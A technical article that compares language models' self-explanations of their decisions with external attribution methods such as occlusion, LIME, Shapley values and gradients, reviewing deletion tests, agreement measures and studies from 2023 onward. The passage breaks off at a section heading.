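# Agreement between language models' self-explanations and external attribution methods

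## What self-explanations and attribution scores each claim

When asked what drove a decision, a language model can give a self-explanation, which is its own statement of which parts of the input, or which considerations, mattered. An attribution method scores each part of the input for its contribution to the output, without relying on what the model reports. It does this by deleting words or by measuring how sensitive the output is to each one. *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (Saha, Majumdar and Mitra, 2022) describes the aim as finding which features of an input most strongly affect the output. For text, a feature is usually a word or a phrase.

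Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, asked ChatGPT to explain its verdicts on film reviews. One review says it is "never a good sign" when a film's star spends the whole film in a coma. ChatGPT scored each word between −1 and 1 and labelled the review negative, with a confidence of 0.7. It gave "coma" −0.7 and "never" −0.5, which seems right, but it also gave "good" 0.8, the largest score in the sentence, and "sign" 0.6. The 21 scores, including one for the full stop, add up to +2.3, even though ChatGPT labelled the review negative.

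The prompt may explain some of this, since it told the model that −1 implied negative sentiment and 1 positive, and "good" is a positive word. An external method can test the separate question of whether the word pushed this particular verdict towards positive. Occlusion, the simplest such method, deletes the word, runs the model again and takes the change in the output as the word's score. For a shorter review, "not good film", with invented model outputs given further down, occlusion scores "not" at −0.8 and "good" at −0.3, which means that including "good" made the output more negative.

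Comparing such accounts raises three questions. How often do the self-explanation and the external method agree? When they differ, which is closer to what the model did? And is the external method accurate enough to use as a check on the self-explanation?

### Forms of self-explanation

A self-explanation that scores every word is the closest in form to an attribution method's output. Huang and colleagues got a consistent format only by requesting Python code, and worried that this unnatural format might make the scores less faithful. They therefore also asked for just the most important words, roughly one in five, without scores. For a review about the rhythms of a film's subject, ChatGPT listed "rhythms", "experience" and "watch". In ordinary conversation, the model tended to quote phrases from the review. When a user asked whether a review of a *Lord of the Rings* film was positive, ChatGPT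 replied that it appeared to be and pointed to phrases such as "gorgeously elaborate" and "expanded vision".

When a model makes a decision from a record in a table, such as a loan applicant's income and debts, its self-explanation can give a direction for each feature, for example that income pushed towards approval and debts pushed against it. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) compares self-explanations with SHAP values (estimates of each feature's average contribution) for predictions of bankruptcy, loan repayment and licence expiration, and measures the percentage of features on which the two agree.

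Free text is the least structured form. It may be a paragraph of reasons or a counterfactual example, in which the model rewrites the input in a way it says would change the answer. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) focuses on these two kinds. Neither includes a list of scores, so comparing them with attribution requires a conversion. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) computes which input words drove the explanation and compares them with the words that drove the answer. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) instead turns attribution scores into sentences.

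Different forms of self-explanation are not interchangeable, even when they come from one model. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) tests models on deciding whether two records describe the same thing, and compares the features each model scored as important with the features it changed in its counterfactual examples. The two sets of features matched poorly for ChatGPT-5 and especially for Llama-3.1, but better for Claude-4.6. A finding that a model's word scores disagree with an outside method therefore may not apply to its counterfactuals or prose explanations.

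In that study, Claude consistently described its scores as coming from a heuristic inspired by LIME, an attribution method that runs a model on many altered inputs, and added that it had not run the full algorithm. That disclaimer applies to self-reported scores in general. For example, ChatGPT generated the 0.8 beside "good" as text, like the rest of its reply, without running a deletion experiment.

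### Before the answer or after it

ChatGPT wrote its scores for the coma review before it gave the verdict. A language model generates each new word from all the text so far, so scores written first become part of the input for the verdict and can change it. If the model gives the verdict first, the scores cannot affect it and can only describe it, accurately or not.

Huang and colleagues tested both orders on 100 sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of labelled sentences from film reviews. ChatGPT got 92% right when the prompt asked for a verdict alone, 88% when the verdict came before the scores, and 85% when the scores came first. Differences of three or four sentences in a hundred are weak evidence. But if the drop from 92% to 88% is real, the instruction to explain was enough to cause it, because the model gave its verdict before writing any scores.

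Huang and colleagues conclude that a different prompt effectively makes a different model. So for a fair comparison, an experimenter computing occlusion scores for a model that explains first has to send every shortened review with the whole explain-first prompt and keep only the verdicts.

### How the outside methods compute a score

Write f(x) for the model's output on a text x, for instance the probability that a review is positive. Occlusion scores the word w by comparing the full text with the text that lacks only w:

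$$a(w) = f(x) - f(x_{-w})$$

A positive score means that the output falls when the word goes.

Deleting one word at a time misses what words do together. LIME deletes random subsets of words, runs the model on each shortened text and fits a linear model g to the results:

$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i$$

Here z_i is 1 if word i stayed in and 0 if it went, and the coefficient φ_i is the score of word i. LIME picks the coefficients that minimise

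$$\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(x_z) - g(z)\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

where x_z is the shortened text, the weight π gives more influence to texts that are closer to the original, and Ω penalises complicated explanations.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, give the formula for d features, with v(S) as the output when only the features in the set S are present:

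$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

N is the set of all features. The Shapley value of feature i is the average change in the output when i is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features one at a time, starting from none. The scores always add up to the difference between the output with every feature present and the output with none. Computing them exactly takes 2^d evaluations for d features, which becomes infeasible beyond about twenty features, so SHAP, the family of methods built on this idea, mostly estimates them. KernelSHAP does this using LIME's regression without the penalty, and with a specific set of weights that makes the coefficients equal the Shapley values when the regression covers every subset of features.

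This leaves open what "absent" means. An experimenter can simply delete a word, but has to replace an applicant's income with other values if the model requires one. One option is to use incomes from any other records. Another is to use only incomes that are plausible given the rest of the applicant's file. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two options are equivalent only if the features are independent, which the columns of a loan file seldom are.

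Gradient-based methods delete nothing. Inside the model each token (a word or piece of a word) is a vector of numbers, and the gradient measures how fast the output changes as those numbers change. Gradient times input multiplies the two:

$$\phi_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

For a token, the product runs over the components of its vector. The weakness is that a gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the input. Sarpong and Commey illustrate it with the function f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). Moving x from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.993, yet at x = 1 the curve has flattened and gradient times input comes to 0.034. Integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′, which stands for "no information", to the real input:

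$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

That recovers the full 0.993. It also makes the scores depend on the baseline. For f = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1), a baseline of (0, 0) gives each feature half of the credit, and a baseline of (1, 0) gives all of it to the second.

Relevance propagation starts from the output and hands it back through the network layer by layer. Each unit j divides the relevance R_j it has received among the units i that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

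$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j, \qquad z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$$

where w_ij is the weight of the connection. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so what arrives at the input words adds up to the output. Language models built as transformers need additional rules for their attention layers, which mix information between tokens.

The methods differ a good deal in what they need from the model and in how much computing they take:

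| Method | Access | Work per explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Text output or probabilities | One run per word, plus one |
| LIME | Text output or probabilities | One run per sampled text |
| Exact Shapley values | Text output or probabilities | Two to the power of the number of words |
| Gradient times input | Weights | One forward and one backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | Weights | Typically 20 to 300 such pairs of passes |
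| Relevance propagation | Weights | One forward and one backward pass |

Researchers outside the company cannot compute gradients for a closed commercial model, which limits the comparisons they can run. In 2023, ChatGPT did not provide token probabilities either, so for f, Huang and colleagues used the confidence figure that the model wrote after its verdict. Their occlusion and LIME scores therefore depend on the model's self-reported confidence. Each LIME explanation took about twenty minutes because it required an average of 183 altered texts per sentence.

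### A worked example

In the "not good film" example, a model might give a positive-sentiment score of 0.1 to both the full phrase and "not good". It would give 0.9 to any text with "good" but no "not", 0.4 to any text with "not" but no "good", and 0.5 to "film" alone or to an empty text.

Occlusion deletes each of the three words in turn. Deleting "not" raises the score from 0.1 to 0.9, so "not" gets 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. Deleting "good" raises it to 0.4, so "good" gets 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3. Deleting "film" doesn't change the score, so "film" gets 0.

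Shapley values average each word's effect on the score over the six possible orders of adding the words to an empty phrase. "Not" lowers the score from 0.5 to 0.4 in the half of the orders where it comes before "good", and from 0.9 to 0.1 in the other half, so its value is the average of −0.1 and −0.8, or −0.45. "Good" adds 0.4 when it comes before "not" and subtracts 0.3 when it comes after, for an average of +0.05. These values add up to −0.4, which is the change in score from 0.5 to 0.1, while the occlusion values add up to −1.1.

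A linear model fitted to all eight texts with equal weights also gives −0.45 for "not" and +0.05 for "good", because only two of the words interact. It fits badly, with every prediction off by 0.175, because a sum of separate word scores can't reproduce a "not" that reverses "good". LIME's weights change the coefficients. If each deleted word halves a text's weight and there is no penalty, they become −0.57 for "not" and −0.07 for "good". The coefficient for "good" turns negative once each deletion reduces a text's weight by more than a quarter, and steeper weighting brings both coefficients closer to occlusion's scores.

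The two methods disagree about whether "good" helped or hurt the film, but neither is mistaken. Occlusion measures the word's effect in the finished phrase, where "not" has already reversed its meaning, while the Shapley value averages its effect over fragments that no reviewer wrote. Sarpong and Commey conclude that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share such choices about what to measure. A self-explanation doesn't specify any such choice. ChatGPT's 0.8 for "good" in the coma review could be a poor estimate of an occlusion score, a fair estimate of some average effect, or just the word's usual connotation, and the reader can't tell which from the reply.

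### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties that researchers often confuse. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning behind the model's decision, and plausible if it convinces people. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. In that situation, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

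They therefore argue that human judgement should not be used to test faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation was right would already understand the model and would not need one. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though every highlight was random.

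The same caution applies to human rationales, the words that annotators mark as evidence for a label. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain et al., 2019) collects seven datasets with such rationales and treats a match with them as a sign of plausibility only. A model may reach the annotators' label in a way that none of them would. This matters especially for self-explanations, because a model trained on human writing could produce the words a person would highlight regardless of what it relied on.

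Jacovi and Goldberg also point out that any list of word scores relies on the assumption that the parts of an input contribute independently. The phrase "not good film" breaks that assumption because "not" changes what "good" contributes. Every explanation simplifies, so a search for counterexamples will always find some. They would therefore rather have researchers measure how faithful a method is, on which tasks and for which inputs, and they do not conclude that word scores are useless.

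### Measures of agreement

Raw scores from different methods are not comparable, because a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value are different quantities. Of the 25 data scientists whom Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, 24 held this view. What they compared in their own work was which features came out on top, in what order and with what sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into measures. The basic one is top-k overlap, which they call feature agreement:

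$$\frac{|\,\mathrm{top}_k(E_a) \cap \mathrm{top}_k(E_b)\,|}{k}$$

where top_k(E) is the set of the k features with the largest scores in explanation E, regardless of sign. Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it holds the same position in both lists. Sign agreement counts it only if both explanations give it the same direction, and signed rank agreement demands both. For a chosen set of features, such as all the words in a sentence, they use Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from 1 for identical orderings to −1 for reversed ones, and the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

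For "not good film" with k = 2, the occlusion and Shapley scores both rank "not" first and "good" second, so top-k overlap and rank agreement are both 1. Sign agreement is 0.5 because the two methods give "good" different signs. Over all three words, ranking by size alone gives a rank correlation of 1, while ranking from most positive to most negative gives 0.5. Since the result depends on the measure, a report that two explanations "agree" means little unless it names the measure used.

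Interpreting an overlap score also requires knowing k and the total number of features, n, because two random choices of k features share a fraction k/n of their features on average. In one experiment, Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of seven features, where the overlap expected by chance is 0.71 and any two explanations must share at least three features. For news sentences, they compared the top quarter of the words, where chance gives about 0.25. An overlap of 0.6 would be below chance in the first case and well above it in the second.

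Even high agreement between a self-explanation and an attribution score doesn't show that either is faithful to the model, because both may be wrong in the same way. Testing faithfulness requires comparing the explanations with a cause that the experimenters planted or testing them against the model's behaviour.

### Deletion tests

The usual behavioural test removes the words that an explanation calls important and watches the output. DeYoung and colleagues define two versions. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives to the class it predicted, and r the words that the explanation selects:

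$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

The first measures how far the probability falls when the selected words are removed, so a high value is good. The second measures how far it falls when only the selected words are kept, so a low value is good. Huang and colleagues apply both to self-explanations, using the model's top k words as r.

In the running example, the model predicts the negative class with a probability of 0.9. An explanation that selects only "not" has a comprehensiveness of 0.8, because the probability of negative falls to 0.1 for "good film", and a sufficiency of 0.3. An explanation that selects "not" and "good" has a perfect sufficiency of 0. But although it names both words the prediction depends on, its comprehensiveness is only 0.4, half that of the first explanation, because "film" alone is still negative with a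 probability of 0.5.

The tests also favor some methods over others. For a single word, comprehensiveness equals the occlusion score, apart from the sign. Huang and colleagues observe that occlusion also does well on a related test, which checks whether deleting the top-ranked word changes the model's prediction, because occlusion ranks words by almost the same experiment. A self-explanation is therefore at a disadvantage when it is compared with occlusion on such a test.

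## Word scores from the model compared with occlusion and LIME

In October 2023, Huang and colleagues published what they believed was the first rigorous study of the word scores a language model gives to explain its own decisions. ChatGPT labelled 100 sentences from film reviews and, before or after giving each label, either scored every word or listed the few most important ones. Huang and colleagues then computed occlusion and LIME scores for the same sentences and ran deletion tests on all the explanations. The self-explanations did about as well as occlusion and LIME, although the three methods differed widely in which words they ranked as important. But the confidence figures ChatGPT gave were round numbers that often stayed the same when a word was deleted, so the near-equal results are hard to interpret. Later studies that used token probabilities instead of these figures found that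 the external methods did better.

### The same prompt for every method

Huang and colleagues computed the occlusion and LIME scores with the same full prompt that produced the self-explanations, although a prompt that asked only for a verdict would have needed less compute. The two prompts lead to different verdicts on some reviews, so occlusion scores from the verdict-only prompt could explain a different verdict from the one the self-explanation is about.

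Using the full prompt, which asks for both word scores and a verdict, matters most when the scores come first. If an experimenter deletes "like" from "I really like this movie", ChatGPT writes new scores for the shortened sentence before giving a new verdict. The deletion may affect the verdict partly by changing those scores, and a prompt that asks only for the verdict would miss that part of the effect.

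The same caution applies to comparing ChatGPT's explanations with one another. In a review that praises a "wonderful portrait of a conflicted soldier", ChatGPT gave "conflicted" −0.5 when it scored the words first and 0.8 when it gave its verdict first. Huang and colleagues treat the two prompts as two models, so both scores could be right, each for its own model. The prompts also differed in wording, since only the verdict-first prompt asked how important each word was "to your classification".

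The lists of top words can't meet this standard, because asking for a list changes the prompt. Huang and colleagues saw no way to avoid this, so they treated each list as if an outside explainer had written it.

### How asking for an explanation changes the decision

ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 92% to 88% when the prompt asked for word scores after the verdict, and to 85% when it asked for them before. Asking for only the top words lowered accuracy further, to 83% when the list came after the verdict and 80% when it came before. The 12-point drop to 80% is harder to attribute to chance than the smaller drops.

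Huang and colleagues suggest that accuracy fell because of the nature of the task. Working through the steps of a maths problem often helps a model solve it, but a list of word scores is a poor summary of what makes a review positive, so basing a verdict on one makes the verdict worse. This can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy also fell when the model gave its verdict before the scores. Huang and colleagues note that Camburu and colleagues also saw a slight drop in 2018, in models trained to produce explanations.

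Later papers report both losses and gains in accuracy when models must explain their answers. *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (2026) tested four models on image classification and required increasingly elaborate explanations. Average accuracy fell from 93.8% with a label alone to 90.1% when the models also had to write formal axioms. But in *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025), requiring models to quote supporting evidence raised GPT-4's accuracy by 7.9 points on one dataset and 5.0 on another, with smaller gains for Gemini 1.5. On three other datasets the effect was marginal and sometimes negative. The gains seemed to occur with longer documents, where much of the task is finding the right passage, a step that a one-sentence film review doesn't require.

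In that study, the order of answer and explanation also made a significant difference for GPT-4 on three of the five datasets, mostly in favour of answering first. Huang and colleagues' results, 88% against 85%, also favoured answering first. Gemini 1.5 showed no significant difference. *Cross-Lingual Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models for Arabic Medical Tasks* (2026) found that asking for explanations didn't improve results on medical questions in Arabic and other languages. The models put more of their output into coherent justifications and less into choosing an answer.

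A loss of accuracy is a practical drawback, but any change in the verdict is a problem for an audit, even if the new verdict is more accurate. If a company's system only issues verdicts and an auditor's prompt asks for verdicts with reasons, the auditor may be studying decisions the system would never have made. The auditor can avoid this by asking for the explanation in a follow-up question. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) did this in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*. The user asked which word had mattered most only after the model had labelled the text, so the request could not affect the label.

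### Results of the deletion tests

Huang and colleagues used five tests. They measured comprehensiveness by removing words cumulatively in order of their scores, and sufficiency by keeping words in the same order. The other three tests measured the share of sentences whose label changed when they removed the top-scoring word, the fraction of words they had to remove before the label changed, and the rank correlation between the scores and the effects of deleting each word alone.

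| Order and method | Comprehen-siveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Label changes without the top word (higher is better) | Fraction removed before the label changes (lower is better) | Correlation with single-word effects (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores first: occlusion | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| Scores first: LIME | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.50 | −0.02 |
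| Scores first: self-explanation | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.55 | −0.03 |
| Verdict first: occlusion | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.64 | −0.02 |
| Verdict first: LIME | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.02 |
| Verdict first: self-explanation | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.56 | −0.01 |

No method is best overall. The self-explanation has the best comprehensiveness when the scores come first and ties with LIME when the verdict comes first. LIME has the best sufficiency in both orders. Occlusion is best at finding a single word whose deletion changes the label, a test similar to the one that produced its scores. Many of the gaps are tiny. For example, the difference between 0.18 and 0.16 is two sentences out of 100.

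The results differ slightly for shorter lists. Huang and colleagues took the top few words from each method, removed them all at once and compared the results with those for the lists ChatGPT had written directly. When the scores came first, removing LIME's words changed the label in 40% of sentences, compared with 32% for the words ChatGPT had scored highest and 34% for its own list. When the verdict came first, LIME and ChatGPT's list tied at 31%. LIME also had the highest comprehensiveness in both orders, at 0.17 and 0.18, while both kinds of self-explanation scored 0.10 or 0.11. ChatGPT's lists had the best sufficiency, but only by 0.01. Huang and colleagues again see no clear winner, which is fair across all the measures, but LIME led or tied for the lead on two of these three in both orders.

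Huang and colleagues therefore base their case for self-explanations partly on computing time. The standard LIME software by default queries a model on 5,000 altered texts per explanation. They cut this to ten times the number of tokens in the sentence, but each explanation still took about 20 minutes. The full set of experiments took around half an hour per sentence, so they stopped at 100 sentences. A self-explanation comes with the verdict and needs no further queries. They conclude that it could replace LIME and save this time, but that holds only if the deletion tests would have exposed a worse explanation.

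### Disagreement between the methods

The explanations had similar test results but picked out different words. Huang and colleagues used Krishna and colleagues' agreement measures and found high disagreement between every pair of methods in both orders. Occlusion and LIME also disagreed with each other, so the self-explanation was not an outlier.

With ChatGPT, the methods disagreed about which words mattered, and the tests gave little reason to choose between them. This surprised the researchers. Explanation methods also disagree on older text classifiers, but their deletion scores usually differ a good deal, which gives grounds for preferring one.

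### Rounded numbers

Every external score and every deletion test in the study depends on the confidence figure that ChatGPT wrote as text. ChatGPT tended to write figures such as 0.8 and 0.9, so deleting a word could leave the figure unchanged. For example, it gave 0.90 to a review that read "One of the greatest family-oriented, fantasy-adventure movies ever". Deleting "ever" left the figure at 0.90, and deleting "greatest" as well lowered it to 0.80. It stayed at 0.80 after "family-oriented" and "fantasy-adventure" were deleted, leaving only "One of the, movies". Deleting "One" lowered it to 0.50, where it stayed until only a comma was left.

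On these figures, "One" had three times the effect of "greatest", probably because "One of the … movies" still reads like praise without the adjective. Huang and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT can fill in a missing word and process the gap as a small typing error, much as a human reader would. Its underlying probabilities may have changed at each step, but a change too small to reach the next round number would not appear in the stated figure.

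As a result, the occlusion score was exactly zero for 82.6% of words when the model gave its own word scores before the verdict, and for 54.5% when it gave the verdict first. The average sentence had 18.2 words, so occlusion gave a nonzero score to only about three words per sentence in the first case and about eight in the second. The remaining words were tied at zero, so their order was arbitrary.

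The self-explanations were just as coarse. On average, ChatGPT used only 2.72 different values per sentence when it scored the words first and 5.69 when it scored them afterwards. For "Offers that rare combination of entertainment and education", it gave 0.75 to "entertainment" and "education", 0.5 to "Offers" and "rare", and 0 to the other four words and the full stop. These nine items can be ranked in 480 ways without contradicting the scores. When two rankings contain so many ties, some of the disagreement between them comes from the arbitrary order of tied items.

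Huang and colleagues tried to get finer scores by showing ChatGPT examples with values such as 0.8694 and −0.1285. Its scores looked less round, but it still used few different values and copied some from the examples. If "the" scored 0.163 in an example, ChatGPT tended to give "the" 0.163 in the next review. They call this a basic flaw, because the scores then reflect someone else's reasoning, not the model's.

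The clearest sign of a problem is in the correlation test, which compares each word's score with the effect of deleting that word alone. Occlusion defines its scores the same way, so its correlation should be 1, but it was 0.00 in one order and −0.02 in the other. Huang and colleagues attribute this to random tie-breaking. However, ties alone should not normally erase the correlation. If eight words in an 18-word sentence had distinct scores and the other ten were tied, breaking the ties at random would still leave an expected correlation of about 0.83. The average could be even lower if every deletion had the same effect in many sentences, but something else may also have gone wrong.

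One possible explanation is that the confidence figure had two meanings. The prompt asked how confident ChatGPT was in its verdict, so a figure of 0.7 beside a negative label means 70% confidence that the review is negative. But the formula for a changed label treats anything above 0.5 as positive. The outputs Huang and colleagues print seem to mix the two meanings. A review that calls a film "a hideous, confusing spectacle" has a figure of 0.00, which fits a scale from negative to positive. A complaint that a story "flattens instead of sharpens" has 0.70, which fits confidence in a negative verdict, although ChatGPT may simply have misread the review. If both meanings were in use, deleting a harsh word would raise the figure for some negative reviews and lower it for others.

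### Weak tests or mediocre explanations

Huang and colleagues offer two possible reasons why the three explanations had similar test results but disagreed highly with one another. The tests may be too weak to separate good explanations from bad ones. Alternatively, all three explanations may be mediocre, in which case a much better one could exist that disagrees with all of them.

The paper's evidence mostly supports the view that the tests are weak. If the model's output stays the same after most deletions, an accurate explanation and a poor one will often get the same score. Deleting the top-ranked word changes ChatGPT's label 7% to 18% of the time, compared with about 25% for a fine-tuned RoBERTa, an older classifier whose output changes more gradually. The correlation test also gives occlusion a score of zero for predicting its own measurements, so it is little use for judging the other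 methods.

The explanations may also be mediocre. LIME had to estimate around 18 coefficients from an average of 183 coarse outputs, and there are better ways to use the same number of queries. In *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary LIME with a version that removes only a few pieces of text at a time, which keeps the altered texts close to the original. With the same number of queries, their version was clearly better at finding the passages that most affected the summaries written by DistilBART, a small model.

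Occlusion and LIME may also disagree because they measure different things, as in the "not good film" example, and better tests would not remove that disagreement.

Huang and colleagues go further and argue that a person couldn't give a precise number for the effect of removing one word from a sentence of twenty, so it may be wrong to expect one from a model with humanlike reasoning. They propose studies with human participants instead. But occlusion doesn't require the model to report the effect of a deletion. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and an experimenter who can read those probabilities can measure the change directly. Studies with human participants would also be open to Jacovi and Goldberg's objection that people can't see whether an explanation is faithful.

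### Rounding in newer models

Newer models still round their confidence. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for their confidence in answers to questions on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. The models used between 15 and 28 of the 101 whole numbers available. GPT-5.2 gave a confidence of 95 in 42% of cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 in 68% of cases, but only 79% of those answers were right. The models preferred round numbers even when the prompt set an irregular range such as 0 to 73. Repeating the 2023 experiment on these models with stated confidence would therefore probably meet the same problem.

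*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) reports the same pattern on SST-2, a two-label version of the film-review collection that Huang and colleagues used. Qwen3-32B gave only eight different confidence values across the dataset, and more than half of them were 95%. Results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were similar.

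They also propose a remedy. When a model writes "95%", it has assigned a probability to every digit that could have stood in each place. Their method averages over those digits:

$$c = \sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d\,P(x_i = d) + \sum_{d=0}^{9} d\,P(x_{i+1} = d)$$

Here x_i is the tens digit and x_{i+1} is the units digit. Suppose a model gives the tens digit a 70% chance of being 9 and a 30% chance of being 8, and the units digit an 80% chance of being 5 and a 20% chance of being 0. The confidence is then 87 + 4 = 91. If deleting a word changes the chances for the tens digit to 60% for 9 and 40% for 8, the confidence falls to 90. The model may well write "95%" both times, so occlusion based on the written figure would give the word a score of zero.

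On SST-2, this method produced 630 different values instead of eight. It treats the two digits as independent, which isn't strictly true, but the tens digit mostly determines the result. An alternative is to use the label's probability, but across four datasets the weighted digits were slightly better at separating Qwen's right answers from its wrong ones, scoring 0.670 against 0.623, where chance is 0.5. Merdjanovska and colleagues were studying when to trust a classifier and did not compute word scores, so we don't yet know whether weighted digits also make occlusion more accurate.

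Both options need token probabilities, and Merdjanovska and colleagues list OpenAI's and Anthropic's interfaces among those that don't provide them. Researchers can get these probabilities from open-weight models, which is one reason the best follow-up evidence comes from these models.

### Results with token probabilities

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the 2023 experiment that keeps the same reviews and both orders but uses a newer model and replaces stated confidence with token probabilities. Two studies come close in different ways.

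Doi and colleagues stay closest to the original task. They used the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Tulu-2, a 2023 model built on Llama 2, so their results are weak evidence about current models. Each model labelled the sentiment of tweets and then named the single most important word. For occlusion, they replaced each word in turn with "[REDACTED]" and picked the word whose replacement most reduced the probability of the model's label. They checked how often masking the chosen word changed the label.

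On 1,000 tweets, masking the word that the smaller model named changed the model's label 12% of the time, while masking the word that occlusion picked changed it 34% of the time. For the larger model, the figures were 13% and 30%. These gaps are far too large to be noise, unlike most of the gaps in the 2023 table.

The test favours occlusion. When a model is choosing between two labels, if masking any single word pushes the label's probability below one half, masking occlusion's top word will too, because that word reduces the probability most. The 34% is therefore best read as the highest score any method could get. In about two-thirds of the tweets, masking any single word left the label unchanged, so naming the wrong word did not lower a model's score. Where masking a word could change the label, the smaller model named such a word only about a third of the time.

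Doi and colleagues narrowed the gap by training the models to name the words that occlusion had picked. The share of tweets in which masking the named word changed the label rose from 12% to 30% for the smaller model and from 14% to 26% for the larger. Training on the correct sentiment labels alone made almost no difference, so the gain didn't come from practice at the task. But when the smaller model classified news articles by topic, the share fell from 25% to 20% after training.

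The other study, by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, used newer models but a different task. Granite-3.3, an 8-billion-parameter model from IBM, and the much larger DeepSeek-V3 summarised news articles and then ranked numbered pieces of each article by their importance for the summary. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared these rankings with occlusion, their version of LIME and an approximation to Shapley values. To turn a summary into a number, they took the average log probability that the model gives to each token of its original summary y when it reads an altered article x:

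$$S(x) = \frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

where ℓ is the number of tokens in the summary. If removing a passage makes the original summary much less likely, the passage mattered.

They could obtain these probabilities for Granite but not reliably for DeepSeek, so they also used a measure that needs only text. The model writes a new summary from the altered article, and a separate language model judges how well it matches the original. For each explanation, they removed the top-ranked pieces until a fifth of the article was gone, tracked how far the measure fell, and took the area under the resulting curve. Higher values mean the explanation found passages with a larger effect.

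| Model and articles | Measure | LIME variant | Occlusion | Self-explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3, XSUM | Token probabilities | 18.9 | 18.9 | 9.5 |
| Granite-3.3, XSUM | Text only | 15.4 | 14.2 | 12.4 |
| Granite-3.3, CNN/Daily Mail | Token probabilities | 17.3 | 16.9 | 7.1 |
| Granite-3.3, CNN/Daily Mail | Text only | 11.9 | 11.0 | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3, XSUM | Text only | 12.7 | 12.3 | 10.5 |
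| DeepSeek-V3, CNN/Daily Mail | Text only | 14.1 | 13.5 | 13.5 |

The Granite rows come closest to isolating the effect of using token probabilities. With the text-only measure, the LIME variant scored 24% higher than the self-explanation on the XSUM articles and 34% higher on those from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. With token probabilities, it scored about twice as high as the self-explanation on XSUM and 2.4 times as high on CNN and the *Daily Mail*. This supports the suspicion that coarse outputs hid a real difference in the 2023 study, but doesn't prove it, because the text-only measure doesn't round its values as ChatGPT did. The external methods also have an advantage in every row because they were guided by the same measure used to grade them.

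The choice of measure also changes an external method's scores. On DistilBART, with the same articles, the LIME variant's scores based on token probabilities had rank correlations of only 0.43 to 0.58 with its scores based on text-only measures. Some of the disagreement that Huang and colleagues found between ChatGPT's scores and LIME's could therefore come from the use of stated confidence, and might have been different with access to token probabilities.

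DeepSeek's self-explanations came closer to the external methods, and on the CNN and *Daily Mail* articles they tied with occlusion. This could mean that a more capable model explains itself better, but there are no token-probability results for DeepSeek to test this. The better measure also did not separate the external methods on Granite, where occlusion and the LIME variant stayed within 0.4 points of each other.

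*Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* also found external methods more faithful than self-explanations for matching records, but its authors consider the computation prohibitive for large models. They instead used the features a model names in its self-explanation to decide which changes to the records to try first. This matched the quality of the external methods with up to ten times less computation.

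## Highlighted phrases compared with gradients, attention and relevance propagation

Researchers who can download a model can compute gradients and read attention weights as well as token probabilities. Attention weights set how much each position in the text draws on every other position. Neither gradients nor attention weights depend on the model's stated confidence, so they avoid the rounding that spoiled much of the ChatGPT comparison. But researchers have to run the models on their own hardware, and most of the results below come from models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

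These studies also ask the model to quote the words or phrases that mattered most, which is simpler than scoring every word. The researchers compare these quotes with both attribution scores and human rationales. The comparison with human rationales helps show whether a self-explanation reflects the model's own processing or just picks out what a person would have highlighted.

### Food recalls and film reviews

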